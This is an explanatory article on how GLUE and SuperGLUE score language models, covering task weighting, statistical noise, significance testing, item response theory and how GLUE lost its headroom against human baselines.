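# How SuperGLUE separates language models more sharply than GLUE, and why a benchmark's power to tell models apart matters

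## What GLUE and SuperGLUE measure and how models are scored on them

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a benchmark suite, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers train and score language models. They average the task scores into one number. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled GLUE from nine existing datasets of English sentences. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) released its successor, SuperGLUE, a little over a year later, after the best systems had overtaken non-expert humans on GLUE. SuperGLUE has eight tasks that were harder for the models of the day. Each suite has a public leaderboard that ranks systems by their average score.

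Comparisons on these suites often depend on small differences in score. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) reports GLUE scores of 80.4 and 80.0 for the same language model trained in two ways, one updating far fewer parameters than the other. Scores this close could mean that the two models are equally good or that the test cannot tell them apart. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how the models learned the tasks, which examples produced the scores, and how the nine task results were combined into one score.

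### Pretraining and fine-tuning

These language models learn in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large amount of unlabeled text. BERT, a Google model whose variants were soon among the strongest systems on GLUE, trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the word pieces in each passage, masked most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals.

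In the second stage, fine-tuning, the researcher starts from the pretrained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, 340 million of them in the larger BERT), adds a small output layer, and continues training on labelled examples of one task. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. This takes little compute compared with pretraining, but each task needs its own copy of the whole model.

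Parameter-efficient fine-tuning avoids the copies by training only a small number of parameters per task. Houlsby's group inserted small new layers, called adapters, into a frozen network and trained little else. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduces low-rank adaptation, which keeps a weight matrix W fixed, adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) describes a still simpler method, which trains the output layer and the bias terms, which are additive constants inside each layer and make up less than 0.1% of BERT. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) proposes prompt tuning, which puts a few trainable vectors in front of the input and leaves the model unchanged. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) places such vectors in front at every layer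 and trains about 0.1% of the parameters.

Researchers usually claim that these methods match or nearly match full fine-tuning while using a fraction of the storage. Hu and colleagues, for instance, report that RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT, averages 89.0 on GLUE with LoRA and 88.9 with full fine-tuning. Such results support a claim of equality only if the test would have shown a difference had there been one.

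### Training sets, test sets and seeds

Each task has a training set, a development set (often called a "validation set") and a test set. Researchers fit the model on the training set, choose settings using the development set, and take the final score from the test set, which should have played no part in any earlier choice. Devlin and colleagues, for example, tried four learning rates on each GLUE task and kept the one that did best on the development set. The final score needs separate examples because the highest of several scores on the same examples is partly due to luck.

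The organisers keep the test labels private to protect the final score. The labels for four of GLUE's tasks (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI in the table below) had never been public. A team runs its system on the test items, uploads the predictions to the GLUE website, and receives a score for each task and a place on the leaderboard. The site accepts two submissions a day from each user, which slows attempts to fit a system to the hidden labels by trial and error. SuperGLUE has the same daily limit and also caps submissions at six a month.

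Many published comparisons use scores from the development sets instead of the test server. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, used the development sets as test sets because the real test labels are not public. Lester and colleagues report SuperGLUE results on the same development sets they used to choose which version of each prompt to keep. Such scores tend to be a little high. On the smaller tasks, they are also based on few examples. RTE has 277 development items, so each answer is worth 0.36 points.

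Chance also affects scores through the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the run with the best development score. Houlsby and colleagues did the same with five seeds.

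The random seed affects scores far more on some tasks than on others. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of thirteen tasks from the two suites. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on QQP, which has 364,000 training examples, and 12.83 points on COPA, a SuperGLUE task about cause and effect with 400 training examples. They label this measure variance, but their formula takes the square root.

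A suite's average score varies less than the score on its least stable task, but it still depends on the fine-tuning seed. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compares a parent model with two further-trained versions of it on a seven-task average labelled (Super)GLUE. Changing the seed from 42 to 44 raised the parent's score from 68.95 to 69.32. That 0.37-point rise is larger than any gap between the three models under either seed, and the change also reversed the order of the parent and one of the further-trained versions. However, all three scores rose and the same model came first both times, so a comparison at a fixed seed is less erratic than the raw shift would suggest, though two seeds are too few to say how much less.

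### GLUE's tasks and metrics

The counts below come from the dataset page on Hugging Face, which hosts the data. The MNLI figures include both the matched section, which uses the same kinds of text as the training data, and the mismatched section, which uses other kinds.

| Task | What a system must decide | Training | Development | Test | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,551 | 1,043 | 1,063 | Matthews correlation |
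| SST-2 | Is the film review sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| QQP | Do two questions from the site Quora mean the same? | 363,846 | 40,430 | 390,965 | Accuracy and F1 |
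| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 392,702 | 19,647 | 19,643 | Accuracy, matched and mismatched |
| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Does one text entail another? | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow with its pronoun replaced by a given noun? | 635 | 71 | 146 | Accuracy |

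The last four tasks all test textual entailment, which means deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In one item from RTE, a task that both suites share, the premise states that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The correct label is "not entailment" because the premise doesn't mention an accident, although he did have one. A system that relies on what it has learned about Reeve, or on the name appearing in both texts, will get the item wrong.

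Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It can flatter a lazy system when one answer is much more common than the other, and for that reason GLUE adds F1 on the two paraphrase tasks. F1 combines precision P, the share of a system's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of true "yes" cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A system that always gives the more common answer gets a low F1 only if that answer is "no". About 63% of QQP pairs are not paraphrases, and on data with that split, a system that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 63% and an F1 of zero. In MRPC, 68% of pairs are paraphrases, so a system that always answers "yes" gets 68% accuracy and an F1 of about 81.

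The Matthews correlation, which GLUE uses for CoLA, does not have this weakness. It uses the counts of all four possible outcomes: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)]

CoLA is scored by Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and gives uninformed guessing a 0 whatever the balance of the classes. For STS-B, whose answers are numbers, Pearson correlation measures how closely the predictions follow the human ratings along a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rank orders agree. GLUE multiplies all these values by 100, but scores on different tasks still aren't directly comparable, because guessing earns 0 on CoLA, around 50 on RTE and 65 on WNLI.

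### From task scores to a suite score

The GLUE score is the unweighted average of a model's scores on the nine tasks. If a task has two metrics, its score is the unweighted average of the two.

For example, the best baseline in the original GLUE paper, a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors called ELMo, scored 78.0 and 84.4 on the two MRPC metrics, which average 81.2. Averaging the same way gives 73.7 for QQP, 73.25 for STS-B and 74.3 for MNLI. The model also scored 33.6 on CoLA, 90.4 on SST-2, 79.8 on QNLI, 58.9 on RTE and 65.1 on WNLI. The nine task scores sum to 630.25, for an average of 70.0.

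Because GLUE weights its tasks equally, WNLI, with 146 test examples, counts as much as QQP, with almost 391,000. One more correct answer on WNLI adds 0.68 points to the task score and 0.076 to the GLUE score. The same gain on QQP takes roughly 2,700 more correct answers. Five more correct answers on WNLI would raise the GLUE score by nearly 0.4 points, about the difference between adapters and full fine-tuning in Houlsby's experiment.

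At first, WNLI, which counts for a ninth of the total GLUE score, did not separate the baselines at all. None of the baselines that Wang and colleagues tried did better on it than always giving the more common answer, so they entered the score for that strategy, 65.1, for every baseline.

Counting each test example equally would have been worse, because QQP alone would make up 92% of the score and GLUE would mostly test whether models can recognise duplicate questions. It would also defeat a purpose of the suite, which includes tasks with little training data to favour models that apply what they have learned elsewhere. SuperGLUE also gives each task equal weight, which Wang and colleagues say they did "lacking a fair criterion" for weighting the tasks. Its smallest test set, WSC, has 146 examples, the same number as GLUE's smallest, but each answer counts slightly more because SuperGLUE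 has only eight tasks.

Two systems can also have nearly the same average score while performing very differently on individual tasks. Among the GLUE baselines, a network that used ELMo vectors and was trained separately for each task scored 66.4, and GenSen, a sentence encoder pretrained on several tasks at once, scored 66.2. On CoLA, the first scored 35.0 and GenSen scored 7.7, but on STS-B, GenSen was 17 points ahead. A near-tie in the suite score may therefore mean that two models are alike, that the tasks cannot separate them, or that large differences have cancelled out. Only the scores for each task can rule out the last possibility.

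Papers also differ in how they average the scores. Devlin and colleagues give the larger BERT a GLUE average of 82.1, while its official leaderboard score was 80.5. They left out WNLI, which they considered problematic, and took the simple mean of the nine scores they print. MNLI's two sections therefore count as two tasks, and MRPC, QQP and STS-B enter with one metric each instead of two. The averaging rule thus changes a single model's score by 1.6 points, four times the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning.

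## What it takes for a test to tell two models apart

A benchmark's discriminative power, or how reliably it tells models apart, depends on the ratio of spread to noise. Spread is the distance between the models' scores, and noise is the variation that would remain if the models were equally good. Suppose scores on one benchmark range over 20 points and luck shifts each score by about 10, while scores on another range over 4 points and luck shifts each by half a point. The second benchmark separates models better, even though its scores are closer together. Showing that SuperGLUE separates models more sharply than GLUE therefore requires comparing the noise in their scores as well as the gaps between them.

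### Noise from the choice of test examples

Every test set is a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions, and the score as an estimate of the model's accuracy on that whole population. Call the true accuracy p. Each answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so a single answer has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the true accuracy:

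SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If two models answer separate sets of questions, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

Researchers usually call a difference between two scores significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a difference that large only 5% of the time. If one model scores 90% and another scores 92%, each on its own set of 250 examples, their standard errors are 1.90 and 1.72 points, and the standard error of the difference is 2.56 points. The two-point gap is only about 0.8 standard errors, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large more than 40% of the time. With 10,000 examples each, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.40 points, so the same gap is about 4.9 standard errors. Equally good models would produce a gap that large less than once in a million comparisons.

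In practice, test scores vary about as much as this formula predicts. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues found this in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) when they repeatedly resampled the data for three classification problems, two of which were GLUE's RTE and SST-2 with BERT as the model.

The formula fails when questions are not independent. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, a model that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong. Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP after allowing for this, three times the 0.44 the formula gives. SuperGLUE's MultiRC also asks several questions about each passage.

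The formula also applies only to accuracy. For F1 or the Matthews correlation, researchers can estimate the standard error with the bootstrap. They draw n items at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recompute the score, and do this thousands of times. The standard deviation of these scores is the estimate.

For a suite of k tasks with separate test sets, the standard error of the average is the square root of the summed squares of the task standard errors, divided by k. The smallest test sets therefore contribute most of the noise. A model that scores 65% on the 146 examples of WNLI has a standard error of 3.9 points on that task. Because GLUE averages nine tasks, WNLI alone gives the model's GLUE score a standard error of 0.44 points, and the other eight tasks increase it.

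### Testing both models on the same items

Models on a leaderboard all answer the same questions, and this makes comparisons more precise than the calculation above suggests. If a test set happens to contain many easy questions, both models benefit and the gap between them changes little. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

so the more the two models agree on which questions are hard, the less noise there is in the difference.

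For right-or-wrong answers, the usual method is McNemar's test. Suppose that the 90% and 92% models both answer the same 250 items, with these results:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 216 | 9 |
| First model wrong | 14 | 11 |

The 227 items on which both models are right or both are wrong give no reason to prefer either model, so the test uses only the other 23. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With b = 14 and c = 9, the test statistic is

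χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 25 / 23 = 1.09

which must exceed 3.84, the square of 1.96, to count as significant. Its square root, 1.04, is the gap in standard errors. Pairing has raised it from 0.8, but not by nearly enough.

No pattern of answers on 250 items could make this two-point gap significant at the 5% level. The most favourable case is that the second model gets five items right that the first gets wrong, and the reverse never happens. If the models were equally good, five such differences would still all favour the same model 6.25% of the time, just as five tosses of a fair coin would all land on the same side.

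Pairing helps more when the models disagree on fewer items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of recent language models. On most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was close to p(1 − p), about half what the unpaired formula gives. At 90% accuracy, this means the models disagree on about 9% of items, as in the table above.

McNemar's test requires knowing which items each model got right. A leaderboard with private labels and public averages does not provide this, so its readers have to use the weaker unpaired comparison.

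### Power and the minimum detectable effect

*NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways a significance test can go wrong. A Type I error is finding a difference where none exists, and the 1.96 threshold limits its rate to 5%. A Type II error is missing a difference that does exist. Statistical power is the probability of avoiding a Type II error, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%.

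Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give an example with 500 test items. They assume that a new model is truly two percentage points more accurate than an old one and that the two agree on 90% of items, so that only the new model is right on 6% and only the old model on 4%. In simulations of many such test sets, McNemar's test found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 items, this proportion, known as the test's power, rises to nearly 80%.

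Low power also inflates the gaps that do reach significance. In the 500-item example, only an unusually lucky sample produces a significant gap, so significant gaps average 1.9 times the true difference. If only significant results were published, readers would think the new model is almost four points better. With 2,000 items, the average is 1.1 times the true difference.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test would detect with a given power. For 80% power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, so the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. The table shows this calculation for two models that score near 90%, assuming they disagree on 9% of items when both are tested on the same items. All values are in points.

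| Test items | Standard error of one score | Minimum detectable effect, separate items | Minimum detectable effect, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Halving the smallest effect a test can detect takes four times as many items. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. The example mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the differences, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 questions. The recommendation is still reasonable, since the table lists a detectable difference of 2.7 points for 1,000 shared items.

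These numbers matter most for claims that two methods perform equally well. If a fine-tuning method that takes less compute is truly two points worse than full fine-tuning, a paired test on 250 items would miss the difference about four times in five. GLUE has this problem too. On its three smallest test sets, Card and colleagues found that the typical published improvement was smaller than the minimum detectable effect.

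Very large tests have the opposite problem. As Zhu and colleagues point out, two systems almost never perform exactly equally, so a large enough test will show a statistically significant difference between nearly any pair. Statistical significance does not establish whether a difference of a tenth of a point matters in practice.

Sida Wang argues that an ordinary benchmark still needs many questions even if they are very hard. Wang accepts that one question can be enough for a first surprising success, such as a model solving a famous open problem. But once several models solve some of the questions, differences between them can arise by chance just as they do on easier tests, and the usual statistics apply.

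### Noise from training

McNemar's test compares two trained models. A researcher comparing two training methods also needs to know whether the better method would stay ahead after retraining with new seeds. Test-set noise and seed noise have to be measured separately.

Sida Wang illustrates this with 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if both models give the same answers on every run, the gap is no evidence that the second is better, because a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about five points. Conversely, a test with a million questions measures one trained model almost perfectly, but if training is unstable, that model may not be typical of what the method produces.

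Studies disagree about whether training noise or test-set noise is larger. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data had the largest effect, and changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the opposite for a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, with training noise about twice the test-set noise of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-item test.

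The seed results of Zhou and colleagues fit both patterns. On QQP, the standard error formula gives 0.13 points of test-set noise, more than the standard deviation of 0.07 points across seeds. On COPA, which has only 100 development examples, test-set noise is 4.4 points, far less than the 12.8 across seeds. A standard deviation that large suggests that some runs failed to learn the task. On BoolQ, another SuperGLUE task, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, seed noise is only 0.24 points, less than the 0.6 points of test-set noise.

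Zhou's group also measured how often two runs of the same model, differing only in their seeds, gave the same answer. The runs agreed on 98% of items in SST-2 and 79% in SuperGLUE's WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Since WiC has only two possible answers, exactly one run is right whenever they disagree. McNemar's test would use the 21% of the 638 development items on which the runs disagree, and the difference in accuracy between the runs would have a standard error of 1.8 points. A harder task can therefore be noisier even in a paired comparison.

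Averaging over several seeds reduces seed noise but not the noise from the choice of items. If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of s across seeds, the difference between their averages over K runs has a standard error of s√(2/K) from the seeds. On WiC, where s is 2.83, this error is still 1.8 points with five runs of each method. Few published comparisons report either kind of noise. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating error bars, observes that researchers have largely reported evaluation scores without them.

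### Ceiling and floor effects

Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, explains how the difficulty of the questions affects discriminative power. It estimates the ability of each model and the properties of each question, or item, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, use the three-parameter version. The probability that a model of ability θ answers an item correctly is

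P(θ) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here β is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is steepest. The discrimination α sets how steep the curve is, and γ is the chance that a very weak model guesses right. For a typical two-choice item, γ is 0.5, so the curve starts near 50%, reaches 75% where ability equals difficulty, and levels off near 100%.

An item helps to separate two models of similar ability only if one is more likely than the other to get it right. This depends on the slope of the curve:

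dP/dθ = α(P − γ)(1 − P) / (1 − γ)

The slope approaches zero at both ends. When P is close to 1, nearly every model gets the item right, so more ability makes no visible difference (a ceiling effect). A floor effect occurs when P is close to γ, because nearly every model is guessing.

Near the ceiling, the spread between models' scores shrinks faster than the noise. With no guessing, the slope of accuracy against ability is αP(1 − P), while the noise in one answer is √(P(1 − P)). Going from 90% to 98% accuracy cuts the slope to 22% of its former value but the noise only to 47%. A difference in ability that produces a two-point gap at 90% produces a gap of about 0.4 points at 98%.

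The square of the ratio of slope to noise is the item's information:

I(θ) = (dP/dθ)² / (P(1 − P))

With no guessing, this simplifies to α²P(1 − P). An item that a model answers correctly 98% of the time has an information of 0.0196α², compared with 0.09α² for one it answers correctly 90% of the time. A test made of 98% items would need about 4.6 times as many items as a test made of 90% items to separate similar models equally well.

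Guessing lowers the information further, especially for weak models. The table gives the information of a single item in units of α².

| Chance of a right answer | No guessing | Two choices (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.248 | 0.008 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 0.083 |
| 81% | 0.154 | 0.090 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 0.019 |

An item with two choices is most informative at an accuracy of about 81%, and it is less informative at 55% than at 98%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) derives a general formula for the information lost to guessing. It does so for tests of people who may use AI help, with the AI's success rate on its own as the guessing rate. When ability matches the item's difficulty, a guessing rate of γ leaves (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of the information the item would give without guessing. If γ is 0.5, a third remains, so the test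 needs three times as many items.

Making a benchmark harder is useful only up to a point. Replacing tasks on which models score 98% with two-choice tasks on which they score 80% gives almost five times as much information per item, if the items have the same discrimination. Replacing them with two-choice tasks on which models score 55% would give less information than the original tasks. Each test measures well within a limited range of ability, and a new generation of models can move out of that range.

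The average score shows only roughly where a test stands in this range. A score of 98% could come from items that are all fairly easy for the model, or from many trivial items and a few hard ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that two problems that the same share of models can solve may not be equally informative, because their discrimination can differ. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows that high discrimination adds only modestly to an item's information when the item's difficulty is far from the model's ability. In several of the safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the vast majority of items provide little information about a model of middling ability, and a small number of highly discriminating items provide most of it.

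Vania and colleagues used the slope to measure how useful a dataset still is. They collected answers from 18 models, each at five stages of training, fitted a curve to every item, and measured its slope at the ability of the best model. A steep slope there means a slightly better model would probably score higher. To check that the measure could predict progress, they refitted the curves without the four strongest models. Across datasets, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.955.

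The method rests on simplifications. It usually reduces a model's skill to one number, although two models with the same average may be good at different tasks. The three-parameter curve also rises to 100%, which is wrong for a mislabeled item, since better models may be more likely to "fail" it. Some versions, such as the one in *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), add a fourth parameter that lets the curve level off below 100%.

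### Two recent measures of discriminative power

Several researchers have tried to express a benchmark's discriminative power as a single number. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose a Discriminability Score:

DS = (σ / s̄) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the models' scores and s̄ is their mean. They calculated the measure for 15 benchmarks using 11 models. It was 0.74 for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition; 0.16 for MATH-500, an easier mathematics test; and 0.11 for ARC, a set of science questions. They regard a value below 0.2 as a sign that a benchmark barely separates models.

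Dividing by the mean favours hard benchmarks whether or not they separate models better. The models' scores span 39 points on ARC, from 56 to 95, but only 21 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 11 to 32. Yet IFBench's own score is 0.31, almost three times ARC's. The result also depends on whether one counts right or wrong answers. If accuracies have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, the first factor is 0.125. If the same results are written as error rates, the mean is 20 and the factor is 0.5.

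The formula also doesn't account for noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of one problem is 3.3 points, enough to count two models as more than 2 points apart. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of one score on 30 problems is about 9 points. The Discriminability Score therefore measures relative spread, and luck may explain much of a high value on a small test.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures both parts. Signal is the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of scores across the last few checkpoints of a training run (copies of the model saved at different steps), divided by their mean. Because both are relative to a mean, the mean largely cancels in the ratio of signal to noise, which avoids the main weakness of the Discriminability Score. Using checkpoints takes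 less compute than new training runs, and in a test with one-billion-parameter models, the noise between checkpoints closely tracked the noise between runs with different random seeds.

They then used models trained on 25 different collections of text to test whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts how often the ranking of two small models matches the ranking of two larger models trained on the same collections. Across benchmarks, this agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratio, but little correlation with signal or noise alone. HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, had little noise but closely bunched scores, while the harder part of ARC had widely spread scores but much more noise. This is good evidence that the spread of scores alone is a poor guide to how well a benchmark tells models apart.

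The ratio also has limits. It depends on which models a researcher includes, because adding one very weak model can increase the largest difference between two models without making similar models any easier to separate. A more serious problem is that the checkpoints all answer the same questions, so the ratio does not measure how much the ranking depends on the choice of questions. One of the study's more surprising results was that 16 subject areas of the knowledge test MMLU had a higher ratio than the whole test and predicted rankings better. But the small and large models answered the same questions there too, so this does not show that the shorter test would rank models equally well on new questions. Other measures focus on the top of the leaderboard. For example, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies a saturation index to the gap between the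 best few scores.

### Discriminative power is not validity

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. It can separate models reliably without being valid. Suppose that in an entailment task, the hypothesis usually shares more words with the premise when the answer is "entailment". A model could then do well by counting shared words. Even if the task's items had high discrimination and its scores had little noise, it would rank models partly by how well they exploit this pattern.

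Vania and colleagues found that the most discriminating items in their study came from tasks in which a model selects a stretch of text from a passage. They warn that the large number of possible answers may explain this, and that such tasks may rarely require reasoning, since the answer is always in the passage.

Qian and colleagues looked for a related fault by counting how often a smaller model solves an item that a larger model from the same family gets wrong. They conclude that benchmarks rarely combine high discriminability with a low rate of such reversals. Their results support this only in part, because the three benchmarks with the highest Discriminability Scores, all in mathematics, also have few enough reversals to pass their threshold. Very hard tests have an advantage on this measure, because a small model that solves almost nothing can cause few reversals. A low rate shows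 only that the items favour larger models, which could also be better at exploiting an unintended pattern.

Adding test items makes scores more precise but does not change what the test measures. In the entailment example, going from 250 items to 10,000 would reduce the standard error by a factor of more than six, but the test would still measure how well models count shared words.

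## How GLUE ran out of headroom

Headroom is the gap between the best current score and a reference level, usually the score of human annotators. GLUE's headroom disappeared in a little over a year. The table compares the scores listed in the SuperGLUE paper (Wang et al.), plus one from May 2019, with the human baseline of 87.1 from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019).

| System | GLUE score | Headroom left |
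|---|---|---|
| Best baseline without pretraining above the level of single words | 63.7 | 23.4 |
| Network with ELMo word vectors | 66.5 | 20.6 |
| GPT | 72.8 | 14.3 |
| BERT | 80.2 | 6.9 |
| BERT fine-tuned on several tasks together, May 2019 | 83.9 | 3.2 |
| XLNet, July 2019 | 88.4 | −1.3 |

ELMo supplies only word vectors. Starting with GPT, an OpenAI model from June 2018, researchers fine-tuned the whole pretrained network. GPT and BERT scored 6.3 and 7.4 points higher on GLUE than the systems listed before them. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in scores mainly to larger models, more text and more compute, along with better network designs.

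Papers use different baseline scores for GLUE. Some use 66.5, from an ELMo network trained separately for each task, and others use 70.0, from a version trained on all the tasks at once. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced GPT, lists the two at 64.8 and 68.9. The first version of the GLUE paper gives its best baseline an average of only 60.3. The nine task scores printed beside that figure add up to 603, so Wang and colleagues seem to have divided by ten instead of nine, and the correct average is 67.0. BERT's reported score also varies slightly, from 80.2 in the SuperGLUE paper to 80.4 in an early version of the BERT paper and 80.5 on the leaderboard.

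### How people scored

Earlier estimates of human performance covered single tasks and used different methods, so Nangia and Bowman wanted one method for all nine GLUE tasks. They hired crowdworkers, gave them short instructions, and had each one label 20 examples from the development set, with the correct answers available for checking. Anyone who got at least 65% right could go on to the real task.

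For each task, Nangia and Bowman drew 500 random test items (145 for WNLI) and collected labels from five workers per item. They took the majority vote, or the average for STS-B's similarity ratings, and the GLUE organisers scored the results against the private labels. For tasks with two metrics, the table below shows their average. The last two columns cover only the items on which all five workers agreed.

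| Task | People | BERT | Multi-task BERT | People, unanimous items | BERT, unanimous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 | 83.6 | 69.2 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 87.4 | 89.7 | 91.9 | 90.8 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 | 96.8 | 89.1 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 81.8 | 85.3 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 98.9 | 93.6 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
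| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 | 97.4 | 73.0 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 97.5 | 59.3 |
| GLUE score | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 93.7 | 83.5 |

Nangia and Bowman call the multi-task model BigBird, a name now better known from an unrelated model for long documents. BigBird's QNLI score comes from a revised test set, on which BERT scored 1.6 points higher than on the original, so the comparison on that task slightly favors BigBird.

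Both models already beat people on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. The largest gap was on QQP, where BERT's F1 was 12.6 points higher than theirs. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the material behind the original labels and struggled to write short instructions that matched those labels. BERT could learn the labelling conventions from 364,000 examples, while the human annotators had seen 20. BERT's lead on QQP is therefore weak evidence that it understood the questions better.

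The baseline is also a conservative estimate of human performance, as Nangia and Bowman stress. On CoLA, an earlier study with linguistics PhD students as annotators found a score of 71.3, almost five points above the crowdworkers. The baseline also has sampling error. A score of 93.6 on 500 RTE items has a standard error of 1.1 points. The four tasks scored by accuracy alone (SST-2, QNLI, RTE and WNLI) give the human average a standard error of 0.27 points, and the other five tasks increase it. XLNet scored 1.3 points above briefly trained crowdworkers, whose scores are well below the best that people can do.

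### WNLI and the last of the headroom

Most of the headroom left on GLUE in May 2019 was on one task, WNLI. People scored 95.9 on it and both models scored 65.1, the score for always giving the more common answer. That 30.8-point gap makes a difference of 3.4 points in the nine-task average, and multi-task BERT was only 3.2 points behind people overall. On the other eight tasks, it already matched people, averaging 86.2 to their 85.9.

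Several research teams had justified their poor results on WNLI by suggesting that the task was broken. They had some grounds, because many premises in the training set reappear in the development set with a different hypothesis and the opposite label, so a system that memorises the training set can score far below chance. Nangia and Bowman still took the models' failure seriously, because people did very well on the task. They thought the failure showed that neural networks struggle when the training set is small and offers no simple cues.

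Within months, researchers had raised accuracy on WNLI to 90.4% by generating extra training examples with simple rules. Going from 65.1% to 90.4% on this task adds 2.8 points to a system's GLUE score. If XLNet's 88.4 includes that gain, it would have scored about 85.6 without it, below the human baseline. When models passed the human baseline on GLUE may therefore have depended on a task with 146 test items.

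### Unclear labels

The human score of 87.1 is about 13 points below a perfect score. People may have lost those points because the items are hard or because the labels are unclear. Nangia and Bowman used the unanimous items to try to separate these explanations. They reasoned that difficult items would lower scores for both crowdworkers and BERT, while vague guidelines would lower the crowdworkers' scores much more, because BERT learns the labeling conventions from large training sets.

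On items where all annotators agreed, people's score rose by 6.6 points and BERT's by 3.0, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. People overtook BERT on MRPC and QNLI but not on QQP. The wider gap suggests that ambiguous labels caused part of GLUE's apparent ceiling, and that models had more room to improve on the clear items than their overall scores indicated.

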